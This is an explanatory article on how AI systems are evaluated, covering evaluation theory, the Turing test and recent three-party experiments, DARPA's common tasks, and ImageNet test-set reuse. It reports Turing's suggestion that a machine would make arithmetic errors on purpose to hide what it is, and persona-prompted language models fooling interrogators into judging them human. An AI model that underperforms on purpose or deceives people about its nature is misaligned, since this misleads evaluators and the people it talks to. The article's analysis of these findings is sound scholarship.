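# How AI Systems Are Evaluated, from the Turing Test to Today's Benchmarks

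## What is being measured when an AI system is evaluated?

AI evaluation measures what AI systems do and what they could do, usually by setting them problems and scoring the results. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines it as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. Those decisions vary widely, and a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe to release and a company that wants to know whether it can automate an office task will both speak of "capability evaluations" but mean different things.

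Most of the AI systems that people argue about today are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, they can answer questions, follow instructions and write software. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a browser. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and an agent's score always measures the model and scaffold together.

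People usually evaluate AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. Each problem is called an item, and the grader is the person, program or other model that decides whether an answer is right. A benchmark result shows only how a system did on those items. Readers generally want to know something broader, such as whether the system can reason or would cope with their own work, and most disputes about AI evaluation are about whether the result supports these broader conclusions.

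### Two aims for AI, and two kinds of evaluation

In a September 2014 lecture at a Spanish summer school, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Valencia and Cambridge, traced this difficulty to an old disagreement about what AI is for. The lecture became a survey, *AI Evaluation* (2016). The journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), has largely superseded it, and later authors often cite that version as a 2017 paper.

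The two sides of the disagreement correspond to two definitions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Under this definition, an evaluator picks a task and checks how well the machine does it, which is called task-oriented evaluation. John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". This definition requires the evaluator to find out something about the machine itself, including what it could do with tasks that nobody built it for, which is called ability-oriented evaluation.

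The survey defines an ability, which many authors call a "capability", as a property of a system that lets it do well across a range of information-processing tasks. An ability is necessary for those tasks but not sufficient for any of them. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability among other things. An ability is also a construct, meaning an unobservable quality that a test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to infer it from performance on tasks.

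For people, the two kinds of evaluation nearly coincide. As Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must therefore have learned it, so good chess is some evidence of a general capacity to learn. A chess program's skill is no such evidence if its programmers did the learning. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was the real winner against Garry Kasparov. McCarthy similarly complained that computer chess had turned from a scientific subject into a sport. He wrote that it was as if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and put their effort into breeding flies that could win.

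To avoid the disputed word "intelligence", Hernández-Orallo restates the second aim as making machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. (Chollet quotes this as a paraphrase of McCarthy, though the survey offers it as a step beyond him.) This demanding standard is often unnecessary. If a system is meant to handle one task exactly as its makers specified, performance on that task is the right thing to measure, and Chollet agrees. That measure is inadequate for systems that have to deal with situations their makers did not plan for. The survey's examples in 2014 were household robots, artificial pets and digital assistants, which were then mostly prospects. A present-day language model, which one person uses to translate a letter and another to repair a database, fits the description far better than anything that existed then.

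Evaluation practice has changed less than AI systems have. Burden and colleagues separate papers that report an observed result ("system X scored so many per cent") from papers that try to estimate an underlying construct ("system X is weak at arithmetic"). They classed 57% of the papers they surveyed as benchmarking, which mostly reports observed results, and 12% as work that tries to measure constructs. The gap is large, but the percentages are at best a rough guide to the field, because the papers were chosen for variety and Burden and colleagues warn that benchmarking may be over-represented.

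The division between tasks and abilities is also less sharp than the two labels suggest. Hernández-Orallo ends by treating it as a scale, with single tasks at the bottom, wider classes of task above them, and general intelligence, which would cover every cognitive task, at the top. His later OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposed fourteen abilities for describing AI systems, which sit somewhere in the middle of this scale.

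### How many results become one score

Any evaluation produces many separate results, which the evaluator has to combine. The survey's framework for doing this starts with a set of tasks, M. A single task in the set is μ, and the system being tested is π (a label here, not the number). R(π, μ) is the result that system π gets on task μ, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Results can vary from run to run because the system, the task or the scoring may involve chance. The framework therefore uses the expected result, E[R(π, μ)], which is the average over many repetitions. A system that solves a task in nine runs out of ten has an expected result of 0.9.

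Each task also has a weight, p(μ). The weights add up to 1, and they express how often a task comes up or how much it matters. Multiply each expected result by its weight, add the products, and the total is the average performance:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every task μ in M. With equal weights this is the ordinary average. The worst-case variant ignores the weights and takes the lowest expected result anywhere in the set:

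Φ_min(π, M) = min E[R(π, μ)]

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems, A and B, and tries them on three tasks: summarising a patient's notes, drafting a letter, and catching a dangerous prescription.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising notes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Drafting a letter | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Catching a dangerous prescription | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.57 |
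| Worst case | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

A has the higher plain average, but B has the better worst-case score and also wins when prescriptions count for 60% of the total. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once prescriptions count for more than about 38%, compared with 33% in the plain average. Which system is better therefore depends on how much each task matters, and a plain average gives them all equal weight.

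The appropriate summary depends on the purpose. Burden and colleagues find that benchmark papers typically report averages, while people who test for safety more often look for the worst cases. In safety testing, a single bad failure may matter more than any number of successes. Compromises include the median and the result that a system exceeds on nine tasks out of ten. A best-case version of the formula takes the highest result in M. Hardly anyone would choose it openly, but Hernández-Orallo remarks that researchers who pick the problems used to test their own method can end up with something close to it.

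The results must also be commensurate, meaning that a given difference in R should count the same on every task. If the clinic had scored the prescriptions from 0 to 10,000 and the other tasks from 0 to 1, the prescriptions would dominate the average. Different ranges are harmless when every task is measured in the same unit, such as euros saved. Otherwise the evaluator has to rescale the results before averaging them, and the choice of scale is partly a matter of judgement.

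Some people base a more radical objection on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. If that held in practice, comparing systems by their averages would be pointless. But the theorems apply only if M contains every possible problem and the weights make a problem and its opposite equally likely. Hernández-Orallo answers that real-world problems are nothing like this. One system can be better than another, but only relative to some choice of M and p.

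That choice is manageable in task-oriented evaluation. A firm buying a translation system can collect the documents it translates and weight each type by how often it turns up. The choice is much harder when evaluating an ability such as reasoning. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for reasoning, and it is not clear what it would mean for one of them to be more frequent than another. The formula still applies, but M and p now have to represent the ability, and people can disagree about whether they do.

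Even a sound average predicts the result on a new task only if that task comes from the same distribution as the test and the conditions of use stay the same. In *Metrics and Measurement Methods*, slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, Hernández-Orallo (2021) writes that this is "almost never the case". He proposes instead estimating a profile of the system's abilities and a profile of the new task's demands, and predicting success from the two together. The idea comes partly from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale.

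Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which calls the current state of evaluation dangerously flawed, still uses the survey's way of formalising tasks and performance ten years later.

### Where the results come from

Sometimes an evaluator can work out R without running any test. For simple programs it is possible to inspect the code and prove how they will behave, which Hernández-Orallo calls white-box evaluation. Noughts and crosses yields to this treatment, and so does English draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer solved. Large AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for it, so evaluators mostly fall back on black-box evaluation and judge a system by its behaviour alone. The survey sorts these behavioural tests into three kinds:

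- Human discrimination, in which people judge the system, or compare it with people, by observing or questioning it. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, is the famous case.
- Problem benchmarks, in which the system works through a collection of problems or the output of a problem generator.
- Peer confrontation, in which systems play matches against one another, as in computer chess, so that every result is relative to the opponents.

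Any evaluation can be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well a score reflects what the evaluator means to measure. Validity for a construct such as reasoning is called construct validity. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a reasoning test will get the same excellent score every time, but that score won't reflect how well it reasons.

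The result also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is an official guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It recommends that evaluators define the construct precisely before they choose a benchmark, and that they score every model's answers by the same criteria. It allows more flexibility with prompts. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a bad result is then weak evidence of what the second model could have done. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of may therefore have to adapt the prompts and settings to it, although the models then no longer take quite the same test. Trying to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget is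 called elicitation.

### The survey's guidelines

Hernández-Orallo closes with seven pieces of advice for anyone who designs an evaluation. In plain words they are:

1. Say from the start which systems may take the test, and if people take it too, how you admit and instruct them.
2. Choose tasks and weights that together represent the job or the ability in question.
3. Put the results on a common, bounded scale, estimate the measurement error, and repeat tasks where the error calls for it.
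4. Describe how similar the tasks are to one another, give each a difficulty if you can, and show how the difficulties are spread.
5. Sample the tasks efficiently, and if the test is adaptive, design the procedure for choosing the next task with care.
6. Explain how the scoring works and show a few sample problems, but keep the full set of tasks and their weights secret, if possible even after the test.
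7. Analyse the results beyond the total, and publish them in as much detail as possible.

Chollet reported in 2019 that the field had largely ignored the recommendations of the journal version and of the book that accompanied it.

M is often too large to use whole, and sampling tasks at random by weight is usually not the best way to shrink it, because many of the sampled tasks will be near-duplicates. One example in the survey sorts exercises into five clusters of 20 to 110, takes ten from each, and then corrects for cluster size. Tasks can also be chosen by difficulty, since very easy ones provide no information about a strong system. An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far, with harder items after successes and easier ones after failures. Psychologists had long used such tests on people, but Hernández-Orallo found no AI benchmark that was adaptive. He also objected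 to the habit in machine learning of running 20 problems ten times each, because running 200 problems once each would give more information. He thought researchers preferred repetition partly because it suited the usual statistical tests and partly because preparing more datasets is hard work.

According to the survey, keeping test items secret stops developers from tailoring a system to them and lets evaluators reuse them years later to see whether systems have improved. But secrecy is hard to reconcile with the call for detailed publication, because a reader who learns that a system failed item 212 without seeing the item cannot tell whether the system or the question was at fault.

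## Does passing for a human show intelligence?

In the best-known test of machine intelligence, a human judge makes up the questions during the conversation, so there are no test items to keep secret. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) introduced it as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The game begins with a man and a woman answering typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

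Turing meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he found too meaningless to discuss. If people settled the meaning of "think" from its common use, he wrote, they might as well hold an opinion poll. The game also separates intellectual from physical capacities, since the interrogator can't see, touch or hear the players. Questions can come from almost any field, and Turing's samples include a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. In another sample, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits half a minute before answering 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

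Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was only a forecast about computers around the year 2000. Turing's actual criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman, but many people have since read the forecast as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

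Turing recognized that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would lose because he is slow at arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that if a machine does play well, nobody need worry about it. He therefore never claimed that every thinking machine would pass.

### Chatbots in competition

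ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, was one of the first programs that people treated as possibly intelligent, and Weizenbaum objected to this. It followed hand-written rules, and in its most famous script it played a psychotherapist who turned the user's statements into questions. Users credited it with human qualities anyway, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, turned the game into an annual contest. Judges chatted by text with programs and people, and the most human-like program won a few thousand dollars even if it fooled no one. Early entrants could restrict the conversation to one topic, and the first winner chose "whimsical conversation", where an irrelevant answer looks like a joke. In 2008 the winning program fooled three of twelve judges. Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to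 anyone who could stop it. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, responded by declaring Minsky a co-sponsor. In the final year, members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be machines, which was closer to how people compare and vote on chatbots on today's sites.

The most publicised event of this kind took place at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Its organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer to pass Turing's test, because it had convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Warwick used Turing's forecast as a pass mark, requiring a machine to fool more than 30% of judges. The result depended on a single judge, since fooling nine instead of ten would have given exactly 30%. The same program had convinced 29% of the judges at a contest two years earlier. It posed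 as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity "preposterous" and saw no significant advance on earlier Loebner results, or even on ELIZA.

### Objections to the test, and a defence

Hernández-Orallo objects to the test itself as well as to how people have run it. He regards it as a test of humanity. An intelligent machine that doesn't resemble a person could fail, and an unintelligent chatbot can pass by using tricks, so passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. The test doesn't give a graded score, because the judge only decides who is human, and it doesn't measure abilities separately. It also needs human judges and may take too long to do properly. He doesn't blame Turing, who he thinks meant the game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence.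 In his view, later researchers mistook it for a practical measurement.

Defenders of the test reply that a good interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on the answers. Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a witness why a line in the witness's sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the witness replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness has to explain why that isn't what people mean by the phrase. It would be very hard to prepare stored answers for an exchange like this, since each question depends on the last reply.

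In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) see the Turing test as having the same advantage over today's benchmarks. Most benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a model may do well on them through memory or shortcuts, whereas an interrogator can keep probing a suspected weakness.

This is a good answer to the complaint about tricks if the interrogator is skilled and has enough time. It doesn't address the case of an intelligent machine that fails because it doesn't seem human. It also makes any pass depend partly on who asked the questions.

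### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen first circulated their results in 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. Their interrogators chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Earlier experiments had often used a single chat partner, who could be a person or a machine. The three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare the two and knows that exactly one is human. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned.

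The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The plain prompt contained background such as recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that the model was human. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The baselines were ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given the plain prompt. ELIZA served as a check on the experiment, since interrogators who couldn't identify it as a machine would be unlikely to identify the other models.

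The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
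| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes if interrogators do no better at identifying the human than they would by guessing, which would give the machine a win rate of 50%. With the persona prompt, both models passed. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three out of four games, well above the requirement. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is much weaker evidence. It won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate between about 36% and 55%, so the test could easily have missed a real disadvantage.

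The typical five-minute conversation had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

A small experiment in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers had predicted that the Finnish language and culture would help judges spot the machine, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

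Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argued in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that the original five-minute study wasn't hard enough, because participants had no financial reason to try hard and switching between roles could confuse them. In their own experiment, only 44% of people recognised a model with a persona prompt as a machine after a two-minute chat in a single window. When other people were given five minutes, two windows, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct answer, 71% identified the machine.

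The set-up clearly matters, but this experiment changed several parts of it at once. Its model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about 1/400 as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as the LLaMa model in the San Diego study. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a strong model would fail the harder version. Jones and Bergen suggest trying incentives, expert interrogators and games of an hour or more.

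The results also may not carry over from text to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, people classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. Turing had specified typed answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

### What a pass shows

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, although the model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though only GPT-4o can write working software. It is hard to see how a test that gives those two systems similar scores could be measuring intelligence.

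The interrogators' choice of topics helps to explain this. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators most often cited style of language as the reason for their verdicts. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who had noticed that a witness didn't know something. Turing guessed well how the game would go when he included a wrong sum in his example. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

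A machine that beats real people at seeming human can't simply be more human than they are. Rahimov and colleagues take any win rate above 50% as a sign that something went wrong in the experiment. Jones and Bergen explain it more convincingly, arguing that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. A model can fit those expectations better than a real student does, and its advantage may shrink as people learn what to expect from chatbots.

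A pass also doesn't mean that a machine's text is the same as a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that judges might fail because the text contains no clues or because they miss the clues it does contain. They collected written answers to short stories about matters such as irony and deception, then showed judges pairs of answers, one human and one AI. People found GPT-5's answers harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's, though they still did better than chance. A simple statistical model, using features such as typos and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. GPT-5 also did better than people when it acted as the judge. The study used written answers, not live conversations, but it shows that missed clues can explain much of the judges' failure.

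AI judges also weaken the old objection that the test needs people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiment into a fixed benchmark for automated judges. But a judge working from transcripts can't ask its own questions, and being able to ask them was the main attraction of Turing's game.

Passing the test is now evidence of something narrower than intelligence. With a suitable prompt, a language model can take a stranger's place in five or fifteen minutes of typed chat, and most people won't notice. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability. It matters to people worried about fraud or about who is writing to them online, since a fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a researcher can.

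### CAPTCHAs and the BotPrize

Website owners who want to keep automated programs out have to tell humans from machines, as the interrogator does in the Turing test, but they can't assign a human judge to every visitor. The usual solution is a reversed Turing test, in which a computer is the judge. A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", sets a task that people find easy and current programs find hard. When Hernández-Orallo wrote his survey, a common task was reading a row of distorted letters.

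A CAPTCHA works only as long as people can do its task better than machines. As character recognition improved, programs broke the existing CAPTCHAs, and designers had to distort the letters further or find another task. They could distort the letters only so much, because people still had to be able to read them. A CAPTCHA tests one task, chosen because machines can't yet do it, so passing or failing it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

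In video games, passing for human can be the goal itself, since players may want opponents that behave like other people. The BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, rewarded the program that played a shooting game most believably. The organisers switched off the chat function, so judges had to go by how players moved and fought. The judges played in the same matches and marked suspected bots with a special "judging gun", and the judge whom the others found most human also won a prize. Most objections to the Turing test as a measure of intelligence don't apply here, because the contest was designed to measure likeness to a human player.

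The quality of the judging still matters. Critics pointed out that judges observe poorly when they are also playing and trying not to get shot, and in 2014 the organisers added a second group of judges, recruited online, who only watched.

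## How did shared test sets become the usual way to measure progress?

Few AI researchers had human judges assess their programs, and for a long time many published without any systematic test. Hernández-Orallo cites a count showing that more than 60% of papers at a conference on AI and law had no evaluation in 1987, compared with 20% in 2011. Language research changed faster. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

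Before that, researchers mostly gave demonstrations. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which asked for no deliverables. These researchers demonstrated their systems on toy problems. A demonstration shows that a program can handle the examples its maker picked, but an outsider can't tell how many others it failed.

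### DARPA's speech tests

By the mid-1980s, AI had delivered less than it promised and funders had pulled back, in one of the downturns known as AI winters. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a way to get funding again. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, recounts that DARPA began a speech recognition programme in 1986. Wayne had the standards institute NIST prepare shared recordings, and judged the programme by how well systems recognised the speech in them.

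TIMIT, first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people who each read ten sentences. Its makers divided it into a training set, from which a system learns, and a test set, which they held back to check what the system had learned. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and 92% were white, so a good score was weak evidence that a system would understand people unlike most of these speakers.

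This way of organising research became known as the common-task method. Donoho (2017), in *50 years of data science*, describes three parts: a public training set with the right answers attached, a group of competitors who all try to find a rule for predicting those answers, and a referee who runs each rule on test data the competitors can't see and reports a score. Everyone also has to accept the same metric, which in speech recognition was usually the word error rate, roughly the proportion of words a system gets wrong.

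DARPA's common tasks began as a guard against fraud, according to an AAAS (2011) conference abstract. Kenneth Church called Wayne's DARPA programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and thought this was why it was funded. The tasks also changed how researchers worked. People who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could make a small change to a system and keep it if the score went up.

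Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987 showed that the best AI couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods. In its account, this poor result helped bring on an AI winter. Church and Hestness instead say that the winter came first and that the tests ended it for speech and language. Their order fits the dates better, since funders had already pulled back when DARPA's programme began.

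*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reports that the method soon became established in machine translation too, with DARPA's sponsorship and data from IBM. One of the interviewed researchers recalled that by the time Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency's attitude was "show me the metrics".

### The UCI repository

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, got its shared data in 1987, when David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. The UCI repository caught on because it was easy to use and let people compare their results with earlier ones. Its most popular dataset has measurements of 150 iris flowers, and the task is to name the species. Researchers use it mainly to test algorithms, and they choose somebody else's data because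 they can't have invented it to suit the algorithm.

But no independent party ran the tests on UCI datasets. Researchers had all the answers and decided which datasets to report. Hernández-Orallo describes the usual procedure as picking 10 or 20 datasets and a few rival methods, making little effort to find the rivals' best settings, and then running statistical tests. He considers many of the resulting claims dubious, even those in good journals and conferences.

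Suppose a new method is as good as its rival, and each wins on 50 of 100 datasets. If a researcher reports only 20 of the new method's wins, a significance test that treats those 20 datasets as a fair sample will wrongly show that the new method is better. Few people would do this deliberately, but researchers can select datasets in milder ways without being dishonest. Hernández-Orallo blames researchers' habits rather than the repository. He favours describing each dataset by its complexity, so that people can draw representative samples, and pooling everyone's results, as the website OpenML does. According to *Datasets*, Aha recalls that people understood the limits of such comparisons well by 1995.

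Small public collections have another weakness, which Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch". A program can recognise which of the known problems it faces and apply a solution its makers prepared for that problem.

### The DARPA driving challenges

DARPA also used shared tests to evaluate self-driving vehicles. Its Grand Challenge in March 2004 set a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won the $2 million prize. The Urban Challenge of 2007 added traffic and junctions on a closed air base, and six teams finished.

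These driving competitions were common tasks with a hidden test, since teams received the exact route only shortly before the start. Unlike a score on a dataset, finishing the course showed directly that a vehicle had driven across a desert. But the competitions were slow and expensive. A speech researcher could get a new score every hour, while a driving team got one official result per event, and a single breakdown could decide it.

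### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet brought the common-task method to computer vision on a much larger scale. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. About 49,000 online workers from 167 countries then checked whether the pictures matched the nouns. The yearly competition based on ImageNet ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

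In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, in the ImageNet competition. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. AlexNet beat the previous best result by about nine percentage points, and within a few years nearly every competitor was using the same type of network. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, had carried a stigma. He thinks people needed to see a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood before they changed their minds, and that without one the change might have come many years later.

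*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds signs that speech researchers had recognised the promise of deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

In the 1990s, many researchers had compared methods on an earlier benchmark of handwritten digits, where neural networks did only about as well as a rival method called the support vector machine. On a 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, the best-known digit test, the best network got 0.7% of the digits wrong and the best support vector machine 0.8%. *Datasets* gives such results as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. The digits were too easy to reveal the advantage of neural networks that became obvious on harder pictures.

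### Why reusing a test set should spoil it

A test set is informative because the system hasn't learned from it, so a high score can't come from memory alone. Researchers can weaken this safeguard even without training on the test images. They try a model, look at its test score, change something, and keep the change if the score rises. Some of the changes they keep make the model better at recognising objects in general, but others only suit these particular images. Duda and Hart warned against this "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook, and later textbooks advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the work is finished.

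The size of the effect depends on how often people reuse the test. If 1,000 models that would each get 80% of all possible images right are tested on the same 10,000 images, their scores will vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 81.3%, and whoever publishes it will report an advance that doesn't exist. The error can be even larger when people use earlier scores to choose each new model.

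Some competitions guard against this. Netflix, which offered $1 million for better predictions of film ratings, kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner in 2009. ImageNet researchers had less protection, since most of them developed and tested their models on the same set of images for years.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

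Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage this had done in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They made a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet and one of 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures that were also from Flickr and uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new sets.

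Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the ImageNet models, with their rank among all the models tested.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

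On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among a model's top five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. That drop was about as large as the field's gain over five years, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it would move a score by only about one point. The most obvious explanation, reuse of the old test set, doesn't fit the pattern either. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

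Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and another of their experiments supports this. They had recorded how many workers agreed that each picture belonged to its category. When they built a test set from the pictures with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original's level of agreement as well as they could, it was 12 points lower. All the pictures were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, but choosing different ones changed scores by as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet.

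The study rules out the worst possibility, that years of apparent progress were only progress on one set of pictures. But Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if test reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, their experiment would not have detected it.

### Hardt's argument for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt tries to explain why this worked anyway. He argues in a summary published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks are useful for how they rank models, and that the scores themselves don't carry over even to very similar data.

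His evidence goes beyond the rebuilt ImageNet test. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also made ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order.

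A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how scores can change while the order stays the same. Give each system a single skill level, s, and suppose that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d. The system's accuracy is then

accuracy = F((s − m) / √(d² + 1))

where F is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. With m = 0 and d = 1, a system with skill 2 gets 92% right and a system with skill 1 gets 76%. Make the images harder by raising m to 0.5, and they get 86% and 64%. Both scores fall, the weaker system loses more, and the order is the same, much as in the real data. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It depends on the assumption that one number captures everything about a system that matters for the test.

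There are two possible reasons why constant reuse didn't reward lucky models. The first is that researchers usually publish only when they clearly beat the previous record. Blum and Hardt made this custom into a procedure called the Ladder. A leaderboard that uses it reports a new score only if it beats the old best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. This stops people from chasing tiny accidental gains, and Blum and Hardt proved that the best reported score stays accurate. The second possible reason is that the models make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck than with the 1,000 independent models imagined above. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

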